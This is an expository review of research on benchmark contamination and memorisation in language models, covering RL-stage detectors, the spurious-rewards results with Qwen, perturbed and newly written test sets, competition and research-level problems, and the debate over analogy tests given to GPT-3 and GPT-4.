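During reinforcement learning, the model reads the problem only as a prompt, so it can get better at answering without getting better at predicting the problem's wording. It also has no fixed solution to memorise, because it practises on its own attempts. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, argue that this removes the signal likelihood-based detectors need. A tester can still measure how confident the model is in its own answers, but reinforcement learning tends to make models more confident about unfamiliar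 problems too.

### How well existing detectors work

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models they had contaminated. They randomly chose half the questions from each of six sets of difficult mathematics and science questions. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the chosen half, with step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model. The detectors had to distinguish these questions from the half left out. Because the split was random, the two halves differed only by chance, unlike the seen and unseen texts in WikiMIA.

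The researchers measured success by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the Poisoned Chalice results. Suppose a detector gives three seen questions scores of 9, 7 and 4, and three unseen ones 8, 5 and 3, with higher scores meaning "probably seen". The 9 is higher than all three unseen scores, the 7 is higher than two and the 4 is higher than one. The seen question therefore scores higher in 6 of the 9 possible seen-unseen pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1.

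The table shows average results for five of the detectors. "Loss" measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own response. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, and Max-K% uses only the most likely ones. LiRA compares the model with a reference model. CDD measures how much the model's answers to the same prompt vary.

| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning on other problems |
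|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Min-K% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Max-K% | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| CDD | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Five of the ten detectors, including CDD, performed close to chance from the start. LiRA held up best, but it assumes that the tester knows what kind of data the model was trained on, which outsiders usually don't.

The leak still raised the model's scores after the evidence had faded. Before reinforcement learning, the contaminated model averaged 47.2% on the six tests, compared with 38.4% for a model trained the same way without the leak. Afterwards the figures were 45.6% and 40.5%, so the advantage shrank from about 9 points to 5. (Wang and colleagues put the remaining advantage at 7 points, but they compare the contaminated model after reinforcement learning with a clean model that had none.)

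In another experiment, the test questions appeared only in the reinforcement learning data, without solutions. The model averaged 39.7%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had never seen them. A Llama model scored about 2 points higher when its training included the test questions, a difference Wang and colleagues don't consider significant. Leaking questions alone at this stage may therefore do less harm than leaking solutions. But the training was short, so these results don't rule out that the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data affected its score.

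The detectors did worst on four models that could already reason well before the researchers trained them on test questions with solutions. This training raised the models' average scores by 3 to 12 points, yet no detector averaged above 0.66 on any model. The models' confidence had risen by a similar amount on the held-back questions and the ones they trained on. When training helps with a whole type of question, the seen questions no longer stand out. Olmo 3 had likewise improved as much on unseen MuSR questions as on the ones it trained on.

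### Detectors built for reinforcement learning

Tao and colleagues built a test set called RL-MIA to study leaks at this stage alone. It includes the 2024 and 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 problems a year. They added half of each year's problems to a large set of reinforcement learning data and left out the rest. They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle, which could not have been in the models' pretraining data.

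Their detector, Self-Critique, relies on the idea that a model rewarded for solving a problem one way will struggle to solve it differently. The tester asks for a solution, then shows the model its own answer and asks for another approach. For every token of both responses, she calculates the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what comes next:

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum covers all possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. If the model is certain, H is 0. If it is torn equally between two tokens, H is 0.69. Self-Critique compares the two sequences of entropies and lowers the similarity score if the responses differ in length. A high score suggests that the model had practised on the problem.

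Tao and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.70 for Self-Critique on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. The best older method scored 0.59 and 0.54, and Min-K% scored 0.49 and 0.42. With only 15 seen and 15 unseen problems from each AIME, random guessing would score above 0.6 or below 0.4 about a third of the time. But Self-Critique scored above 0.6 on all four sets of problems with both models, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

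Self-Critique needs only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each step, which some companies provide to outside users. LaRA, a detector described by Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), needs access to the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers that represents the text so far. LaRA removes key information from a problem and measures how far the numbers in each layer move, and whether they move in the same direction as for similar problems. It also measures how much the numbers vary when the incomplete problem is reworded. It then compares these results with those for problems known to be clean.

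Gwak and colleagues tested LaRA on three models whose developers had published their reinforcement learning data. For each model, they compared 30 problems from that data with 30 from the 2026 AIME.

| Model | LaRA | Self-Critique | Perplexity (overall predictability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Eurus | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

On LIMR, LaRA caught 46% of the training problems while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, too many to be luck. But Self-Critique and even simple perplexity beat it on Eurus. On Olmo, no method did much better than guessing, and LaRA caught 4% of the training problems at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

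Unlike the other two studies, which used random splits, this comparison drew its seen and unseen problems from different sources, so a detector might be picking up differences in style or difficulty. This could explain why perplexity did so well on two models when likelihood-based methods had mostly failed elsewhere. Scoring the same 60 problems with the version of each model from before reinforcement learning would help, because that training could not have caused any difference found there.

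Researchers can validate Self-Critique and LaRA only on models whose training problems they know. If a commercial model's training data is secret, nobody can check whether a score that indicates contamination in LIMR also indicates it in that model. Auditors also can't use LaRA on such a model unless the developer gives them access to its internals.

### Higher scores from random rewards

A strange result with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models showed how contamination can mislead research on reasoning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, but replaced the usual check for correct answers with worse ways of assigning rewards. In one version, a simulated coin flip decided whether each attempt got a reward. In another, the model got a reward only for matching a wrong answer. They then tested the model on the 2024 AIME and on MATH-500,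 a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Its MATH-500 score before this training was 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points | 15.3 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Rewarding Qwen at random, which gave it no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards on MATH-500. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes lowered their scores. On the 2025 AIME, written after the models' training cutoffs, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

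Shao and colleagues suggested that the training drew out a skill the model already had. Before the experiment, Qwen wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the answers without code. After training with random rewards, it used code in over 95% of its answers.

To test the explanation, the researchers made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score by 15 points without any training, but lowered a Llama model's score by over 20 points. Code can't be the whole explanation, because training on wrong answers still raised Qwen's MATH-500 score just as much when the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing code.

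The way GRPO limits updates may explain how random rewards can have a consistent effect. The algorithm limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of training, typically to within 20% of its old value, and random rewards tend to push a probability back when it moves outside those limits. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so the pushes in each direction roughly cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies and the token becomes more likely on average. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, such as writing code or reciting a remembered answer.

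### Did Qwen remember the answers?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen MATH-500 in pretraining. They gave it only the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly.

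In one case, Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the start of a problem about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The model supplied the rest of the question word for word, worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the earlier result and that their experiment ruled out mathematical ability as an explanation.

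The evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500 is very strong, but the second conclusion is overstated. The new problems were uncontaminated, but they were also a different kind of task. If Qwen had no unused skill at ten-step arithmetic, random rewards could not have improved its performance there, even if they brought out an unused skill on competition problems. Wu and colleagues also found that the standard chat format made Qwen's starting score on MATH-500 much too low, and that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to that format.

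How Qwen compares with people depends on which explanation is right. Its original score of 49% understated its ability if random rewards drew out a real skill, but if they helped it recall answers, the 71% it reached afterwards was an overstatement and even the 49% may have been too high.

### What later experiments have settled

Researchers still disagree about what causes the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes them to memorisation, while the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* emphasises the bias from GRPO's limits. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this bias is too small to explain the gains and that stronger models are harmed less by random rewards. It accepts that there is evidence of contamination in test sets such as MATH-500, and notes that Qwen's developers acknowledged a possible problem with MATH.

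*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random rewards also improved a Llama model on two types of task, although the model almost never used code on either. This fits the idea that training can draw out skills a model already has, and that writing code was just the skill it drew out in Qwen.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that random rewards can raise a model's score without contamination. They took saved versions of OLMo 2 from different stages of its training and trained them on newly generated arithmetic word problems. A version from the end of its main pretraining gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. The next version had trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including material aimed at particular tasks. It gained 26.8 points on average from random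 rewards, starting from 13.5%.

The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four gained little or nothing. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Random rewards can evidently help on problems a model has never seen, but not reliably.

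In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with meaningless strings of tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never exceeded 23%. The strings contained no problem to remember, so the instruction must have prompted some general behaviour that training could strengthen. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour could be something superficial, such as producing answers more reliably, rather than better reasoning.

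Nobody has established how much of Qwen's 21-point gain came from memory. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings. Researchers could test this by dividing MATH-500 into the problems Qwen can complete from a fragment and those it can't, then measuring the gain from random rewards on each group. If memory is the main cause, nearly all the gain should come from the first group. They would have to match the two groups for difficulty, since the problems that websites copy most often may also be easier.

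## Do models keep their scores when the questions are new?

When researchers can't tell whether a model has seen a test, they can give it questions that it can't have seen. If the new questions are as hard as the old ones, any drop in the score is an estimate of how much the model gained from familiarity. This method doesn't require access to the training data, and it works whether the model was trained on the old questions in pretraining or in reinforcement learning.

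### Why people have to take both versions

New questions are seldom exactly as hard as the ones they replace. A researcher can correct for this by giving both versions to people who have seen neither, and subtracting their drop from the model's:

effect = (model old − model new) − (people old − people new).

Suppose a model's score falls from 92% to 84%, while people's falls from 80% to 78%:

(92 − 84) − (80 − 78) = 6.

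The new questions seem slightly harder, which accounts for 2 points of the model's drop. Something else, such as memorization or narrow practice, must explain the other 6.

Those 6 points can conceal a lot of memorised answers. On unseen questions as hard as the old ones, this model would have scored about 86%, so it could have worked out most of the old test anyway. To get from 86% to 92% by memory alone, it would need to remember 43% of the answers:

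(92 − 86) ÷ (100 − 86) = 0.43.

The better a model is at a task, the less memorising the test can raise its score. A model that can solve 97% of new questions would score only 3 points lower on them than on an old test it had completely memorised. So while a small drop is good evidence that a model can solve new questions, it is poor evidence that the old test was uncontaminated.

The correction assumes that whatever makes the new questions harder for people makes them equally harder for models, but this assumption can be wrong. Longer numbers, for example, barely affect a person with a calculator but can lead a model without one to make more mistakes. Chance also affects the model's 8-point drop, which could easily be off by 9 points with 100 questions in each version, and by 3 points even with 1,000.

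### The same problem with different numbers

The easiest way to make new questions is to alter old ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the school mathematics test GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. A question about James writing 3-page letters to two friends might become one about Maria writing 5-page letters to three, which takes the same steps to solve but has a different answer.

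For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the altered ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Scores dropped noticeably for some of the smaller models but hardly dropped for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

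GSM-Symbolic describes it as worrying that models' scores varied from one set of altered questions to the next, even when only the names differed, and says nobody would expect this of a pupil who understood the mathematics. But the study tested no pupils, and some variation is unavoidable. Someone with an 80% chance of solving each question will do better on some sets of 100 than on others, and over 50 sets the best and worst scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The gap is smaller if some questions are much easier than others. For Gemma 2 9B, one of the models tested, it was just over 12 points.

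A later re-run weakens the original conclusion further. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test with 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the original study had reported no significant increase. Once the researchers allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. A human control might have revealed the extra difficulty of the larger numbers.

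This doesn't clear the other twelve models. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

Newer models have been steadier. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 altered questions and their originals. When the model reasoned in ordinary language, its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the altered questions. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 versions of the same 100 problems, with rewording, spelling mistakes, new layouts and other changes. The stronger of the four models tested, including OpenAI's o4-mini, handled changes to the wording and layout well.

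All four models did badly when the added text contradicted the task, for example with an instruction to override it. The problem was unchanged, so these failures aren't evidence of memorisation. A pupil might also follow such an instruction on an exam paper.

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026), however, describes language models as brittle, because a model can solve a problem and then fail when the numbers change. Such a failure alone is weak evidence of a lower average score, because a model can also fail the original problem and solve the altered version.

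*A2RBench* (2026) reports a larger drop. Leading models scored only about 40% on its 1,054 automatically generated reasoning puzzles, and replacing the symbols in the puzzles lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 4.6 points and GPT-5's by 17.7. GPT-5 apparently relied on familiar symbols, unless the new ones made the puzzles inherently harder. Testing people on both versions would help separate these explanations.

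### The five small kiwis

The most famous result in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding irrelevant details to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has. Size doesn't affect the count, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones. Every model tested did worse on questions with such details. One model's accuracy fell by more than 65 percentage points, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

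*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat Apple's experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The company had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 1,000 altered problems, of which 945 were usable. The models' scores fell about as much as in the original study.

But many of the details weren't clearly irrelevant. In one basketball problem, officials reviewed three of a player's baskets and counted them as two points each instead of three, which could well change his total. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 details as irrelevant. On problems with those details, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The GPT-4o in this experiment was the version available in 2024, so its recovery must come from the choice of questions rather than later progress.

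The filter has its own weakness, because the judge was another language model. If GPT-5.5 tends to be misled by the same details as the tested models, it would call those details ambiguous and discard the questions that exposed the fault. A second AI judge kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous details is unclear. Giving the unfiltered questions to people would be a more convincing test. If people also adjusted the basketball score but counted all the kiwis, researchers would know which of the models' answers were mistakes.

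### A newly written twin

Altered questions keep the original's solution steps, so a model that has memorized the steps may only need to put in new numbers. Researchers at the data company Scale AI avoided this by having people write a new test, GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K. Its 1,205 problems were written without language models (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

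Most of the work went into matching the difficulty. The writers aimed for the same mix of problem lengths, measured in steps, and the researchers discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. They then checked the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from the old test and 4.36 from the new one.
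- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models whose training data is older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

The human results can't go directly into the formula because they count problems solved in 15 minutes rather than the percentage answered correctly. But they show no sign that the new problems were harder, so difficulty probably doesn't explain a model's drop in score.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new test. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on it, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had learned some real skill. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

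Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the leading models kept their scores on new questions. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without remembering answers. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and a company is unlikely to clean the data for its largest model alone. This favours the second explanation. It also means that GSM8K may have been in the leading models' training data but added almost nothing to their scores.

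Leaked questions explained only part of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more points, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned the text relatively low probability. Its developers had rewarded it for correct steps in a solution during training, and Zhang's team suspected that these rewards had leaked the right reasoning but not the questions. The Llemma models dropped very little, even though their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

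A twin test is expensive to produce and, like any new questions of a familiar type, it can't rule out long practice.

### Questions written after the model

Mathematics competitions give researchers free new questions every year. The organisers try to make the questions original, and thousands of people take them. In 2025 a group led from ETH Zurich began testing models on these problems soon after each competition. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, and finds strong signs that most leading models had trained on problems from the 2024 AIME.

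They also put the best human entrants' results beside the models' scores on the 2025 AIME and on HMMT, a harder competition:

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 67.5% |
| Top 1% of human entrants | 84.4% | 66.8% |

The best models clearly matched very strong students on these problems, but there is some doubt about contamination. Both competitions took place in February 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August, so the dates alone don't prove that the problems were new to it. Its training cutoff would also have to fall before February.

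The tests are also short. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a model that can solve 90% of such problems might score anywhere from about 80% to 100%, depending on which ones appear. Balunovic and colleagues had each model answer every problem four times, which averages out variation between its attempts but not the effect of which problems were chosen. One year's problems may also be harder than the last year's. But competitions record how people did each year, so a researcher could put both years' results into the formula, provided the entrants were similarly able.

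These competitions soon became too easy for the best models. *AIME*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, lists a top score of 98.13% in April 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. MathArena has also retired its competition problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes their replacement, which draws questions from newly published research papers, usually every month. In one part, the model must give the exact answer to a research question. In another, it is told to prove a claim that a recent paper has shown to be false, to test whether it identifies the claim as false.

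GPT-6.1 Sol leads with an expected score of 80.6% on the current questions, up from just under 20% for GPT-5, the best model a year earlier. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reaches 54%. The models can use a computer to calculate but have no internet access, so they can't look up the papers.

Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on questions published before and after its release are "almost always very consistent". That gives the first half of the formula. The second half, people's scores on the same questions, is harder to get because few mathematicians could answer research questions from so many fields. An older model could stand in for people, as GPT-2 did for GSM1k. If both sets of questions appeared after that model's cutoff and it does equally well on them, they are probably about equally hard.

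Tests whose questions change regularly are now common, but when Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination*, they found no standard criteria for judging such tests.

### Does it help to keep a test private?

A test maker can also keep the questions secret and run the test for anyone who asks. This protects against web crawlers, but Balunovic and colleagues complain that nobody but the test maker can verify the results and that some organisations have had privileged access to secret tests. Testing a commercial model also weakens the secrecy, because the researcher has to send the questions to the company that runs it. Scale AI kept GSM1k private at first and assumed that companies wouldn't train on such requests, but it held back a few extra problems in case they did.

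If leaked questions were the main reason for rising scores, private tests should stay useful for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, looked for this difference in 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models score so close together, near the highest score yet achieved, that the test can no longer tell them apart. To measure this, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, and convert the result R into an index between 0 and 1:

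S = e^(−R²).

Suppose a benchmark has 2,500 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The study's method gives an uncertainty of 5.7 points. Dividing the 2-point gap by that uncertainty gives an R of 0.35 and so an S of 0.88, which counts as high saturation.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests. A benchmark's age and size predicted saturation most consistently, with older and smaller tests more saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because scores on a larger test are less uncertain. With 40,000 questions, the same 2-point gap would give an index of only 0.61.

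The finding about privacy is weak evidence, since only four of the 60 tests were private. Even if keeping tests private halved the rate of saturation, four tests would probably be too few to show it. The index also measures how close the top models are to each other rather than how much leaks have inflated their scores, so it can't distinguish five equally contaminated models from five equally capable ones.

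Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed type of test, even without seeing its questions. Real improvement would also raise scores in much the same way. MathArena gives better evidence of the cause. Its best score on questions taken from recent papers rose about fourfold in a year. Contamination is not a plausible explanation for that rise, though it can still add many points to a model's score on an old public test.

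### Problems nobody had solved

Someone could still leak the answer to a new exam question, because whoever wrote the question knows the answer. An unsolved problem has no known answer, so if a model solves one, researchers can rule out recall of the answer without searching the training data.

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two well-known hypotheses in computer science in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The best methods took roughly n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The other hypothesis set a similar limit of n³ for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. The new methods lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. These reductions are enough to disprove both hypotheses, although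 the 3SUM method would save only about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors.

According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. No proof existed before then, so the model couldn't have read one. Familiarity with the field could even have misled it, since researchers had for years assumed the hypotheses were true to show that other problems were hard.

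OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports new results on ten problems in subjects from group theory to cryptography. An internal version of the model Astra found the solutions, using tokens that would cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charges for another model. People then worked with the model to write up the results, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In May, OpenAI (2026) had announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

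These models must have built on published ideas, and some steps may have close precedents in their training data. Human mathematicians also build on ideas and steps from papers they have read. Combining known ideas into a proof that specialists had not found is reasoning by any ordinary standard, so these results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat their training data.

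A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a model succeeds, because it leaves out the failed attempts. MathArena's research questions partly address this. In August 2026, 25 of the 57 questions in its exact-answer test came from papers that had just settled an open problem. Every model was tested on the same 57 questions, so its score includes its failures.

New proofs also aren't evidence of sample efficiency. The model that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis may have trained on most of the published work in its field, along with trillions of words about everything else. A mathematician who found the same proof would have read a tiny fraction of that, and the proof would look the same. In Chollet's terms, solving an open problem shows that a system can handle something very different from what it has practised on, but his measure of intelligence also divides by the knowledge and experience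 that went into the solution. To find out how much of the training text was needed, someone would have to train similar models on much less of it and see which proofs they could still find.

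## What happened when tests from psychology were given to models?

Psychologists have given language models many of the tests they use to study human thought. They reuse the same puzzles and stories for decades and print them in papers and textbooks, often with the usual answers, so these tests, unlike new competition questions, may have appeared in a model's training data. The best-documented attempt to distinguish reasoning from memory on such tests came in a dispute about analogies that began with GPT-3 in 2022.

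### GPT-3 and the students

To solve an analogy, a person finds a relationship in one situation and applies it to another. Psychologists consider analogy tests among the best measures of fluid intelligence. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave several kinds of analogy problems to GPT-3 and to students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

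Some of the tests were letter-string puzzles, which Douglas Hofstadter proposed in 1985. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

Webb and colleagues also wrote a new test for the study, called Digit Matrices. It is a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known test in which people complete a grid of shapes. This example follows the same rules as one of theirs, with two digits in each cell:

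5 1 | 9 7 | 6 2  
4 7 | 8 2 | 5 1  
3 2 | 7 1 | ?

The left digit falls by 1 from each row to the next, and the right digits in every row are 1, 2 and 7 in some order. The answer is 4 7.

GPT-3 beat the average student on both tests. The study compares their odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. GPT-3's odds were 1.88 times those of the 40 students who took the matrices, and 1.76 times those of the 57 who took the letter strings. If the students had solved 60% of the matrices, for example, GPT-3 would have solved about 74%. The students varied a lot, though, and the best one solved every matrix. The students also did clearly better than GPT-3 at judging which of two stories was analogous to a third.

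Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without direct training in it. They didn't claim that it had learned as people do, since it had received orders of magnitude more language than any person. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the result on the matrices with another model, Mixtral-8x7B, which anyone can download.

### A scrambled alphabet

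In *Response*, a critique first posted in 2023, Hodel and West (2024) objected that GPT-3 might have trained on similar letter strings. Webb's team had acknowledged during peer review that a number of web pages discuss such puzzles. So Hodel and West reordered the alphabet to begin x y l k w b.

They also widened the gap between letters from one place to two. In one problem, x y l k changes to x y l b, and the solver has to change t n j r in the same way. In this alphabet, b comes two places after k and a comes two places after r, so the answer is t n j a. Researchers call this a counterfactual task, meaning a familiar task under an unfamiliar rule.

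Hodel and West gave 121 students at the University of Washington the original problems, problems with the wider gap, and problems with both changes. The students did about equally well on all three. When the problems had both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types and did well only on the two types where the solver removes or rearranges the given letters.

The students' results mattered because Webb had seen the altered problems beforehand and expected people to find them much harder too.

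Hodel and West also checked whether GPT-3 could handle a new alphabet at all by testing it on the scrambled letters without the wider gap. It kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on nearly every type of problem, which they counted as a pass. This threshold is low, since a model whose accuracy fell from 90% to 27% would meet it.

*Response* attributes GPT-3's success on the ordinary alphabet to its training data. This is probably right, but it doesn't require GPT-3 to have seen any letter-string puzzles. The ordinary alphabet is one of the most familiar sequences in written English, so repeated exposure to it could cause the same drop in performance on altered alphabets as memorizing the test.

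### Was the difficulty analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the criticism did not apply to the Digit Matrices, which had not existed before their study. They also argued that the altered letter strings test counting as well as analogy. To see that b is two places after k in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to count along the list, and language models were known to count badly.

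Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested this explanation by letting GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to convert letters into their positions in the alphabet. In the published version (2025), GPT-4 scored 21.7% on the scrambled problems without code and about as well as people with it. The code-running version scored 22.5% when told not to use code, so the improvement came from the code. The researchers also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, with gaps of up to two places in either direction. It was right only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

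In the 2024 preprint, human-level performance on the wider-gap problems meant solving about half of them. With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems that used a gap of one place and 30 of 60 that used a gap of two. The 97 adults recruited online for the wider-gap problems averaged 51.5%, and they found these problems significantly harder than another 99 adults found the narrower-gap ones. Hodel and West's students had shown no such difference, but this result means Webb's expectation about people was not entirely wrong.

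By then, contamination had become a concern for the altered problems too, because the version of GPT-4 tested had a training cutoff of December 2023, after Hodel and West had published their alphabet and problems. So Webb and colleagues made up another alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did about as well on it, which counters the objection that the model had memorised the published answers.

The code experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 did not fail because of a general inability to see analogies. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could handle an unfamiliar rule, because the code removed much of the unfamiliarity. Replacing k and b with 4 and 6 turned the puzzle into an ordinary number series. The reply argues that people also often solve a strange problem by turning it into one they know. That is fair, but the success was that of a model using a tool, and it is weak evidence of what GPT-3 did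 in the original study.

### Testing many variants

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied how much they changed the alphabet. They made 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others from symbols such as punctuation marks. All the problems used a gap of one place. They tested 136 people, recruited online, and three models.

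| | Average score on all alphabets |
|---|---|
| People | 75.3% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% |

People's scores stayed roughly level as the alphabets became stranger. The models' scores fell, and they fell sharply again when symbols replaced the letters.

Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came after or before another. GPT-4 answered nearly all of these questions correctly. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 made more mistakes where letters had moved, so some of their errors on the puzzles may have come from misreading the alphabet.

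A longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), used these checks to answer the argument that the problems require counting. According to the study, a solver needs to know only which letter comes next in a scrambled alphabet, not that b is its sixth letter, and Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed letter-string problems so that arithmetic would play no part.

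This answer is stronger when the gap is one place than in Hodel and West's problems, where the gap is wider and a solver has to count. Even with the narrower gap, the check covers only half of the puzzle, because the solver has to recognise that e is the letter after d and then produce the letter after l. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at producing the next letter but very poor at recognising how far apart two letters were. A comprehension check can't rule out a simple misunderstanding unless it covers every step of the task.

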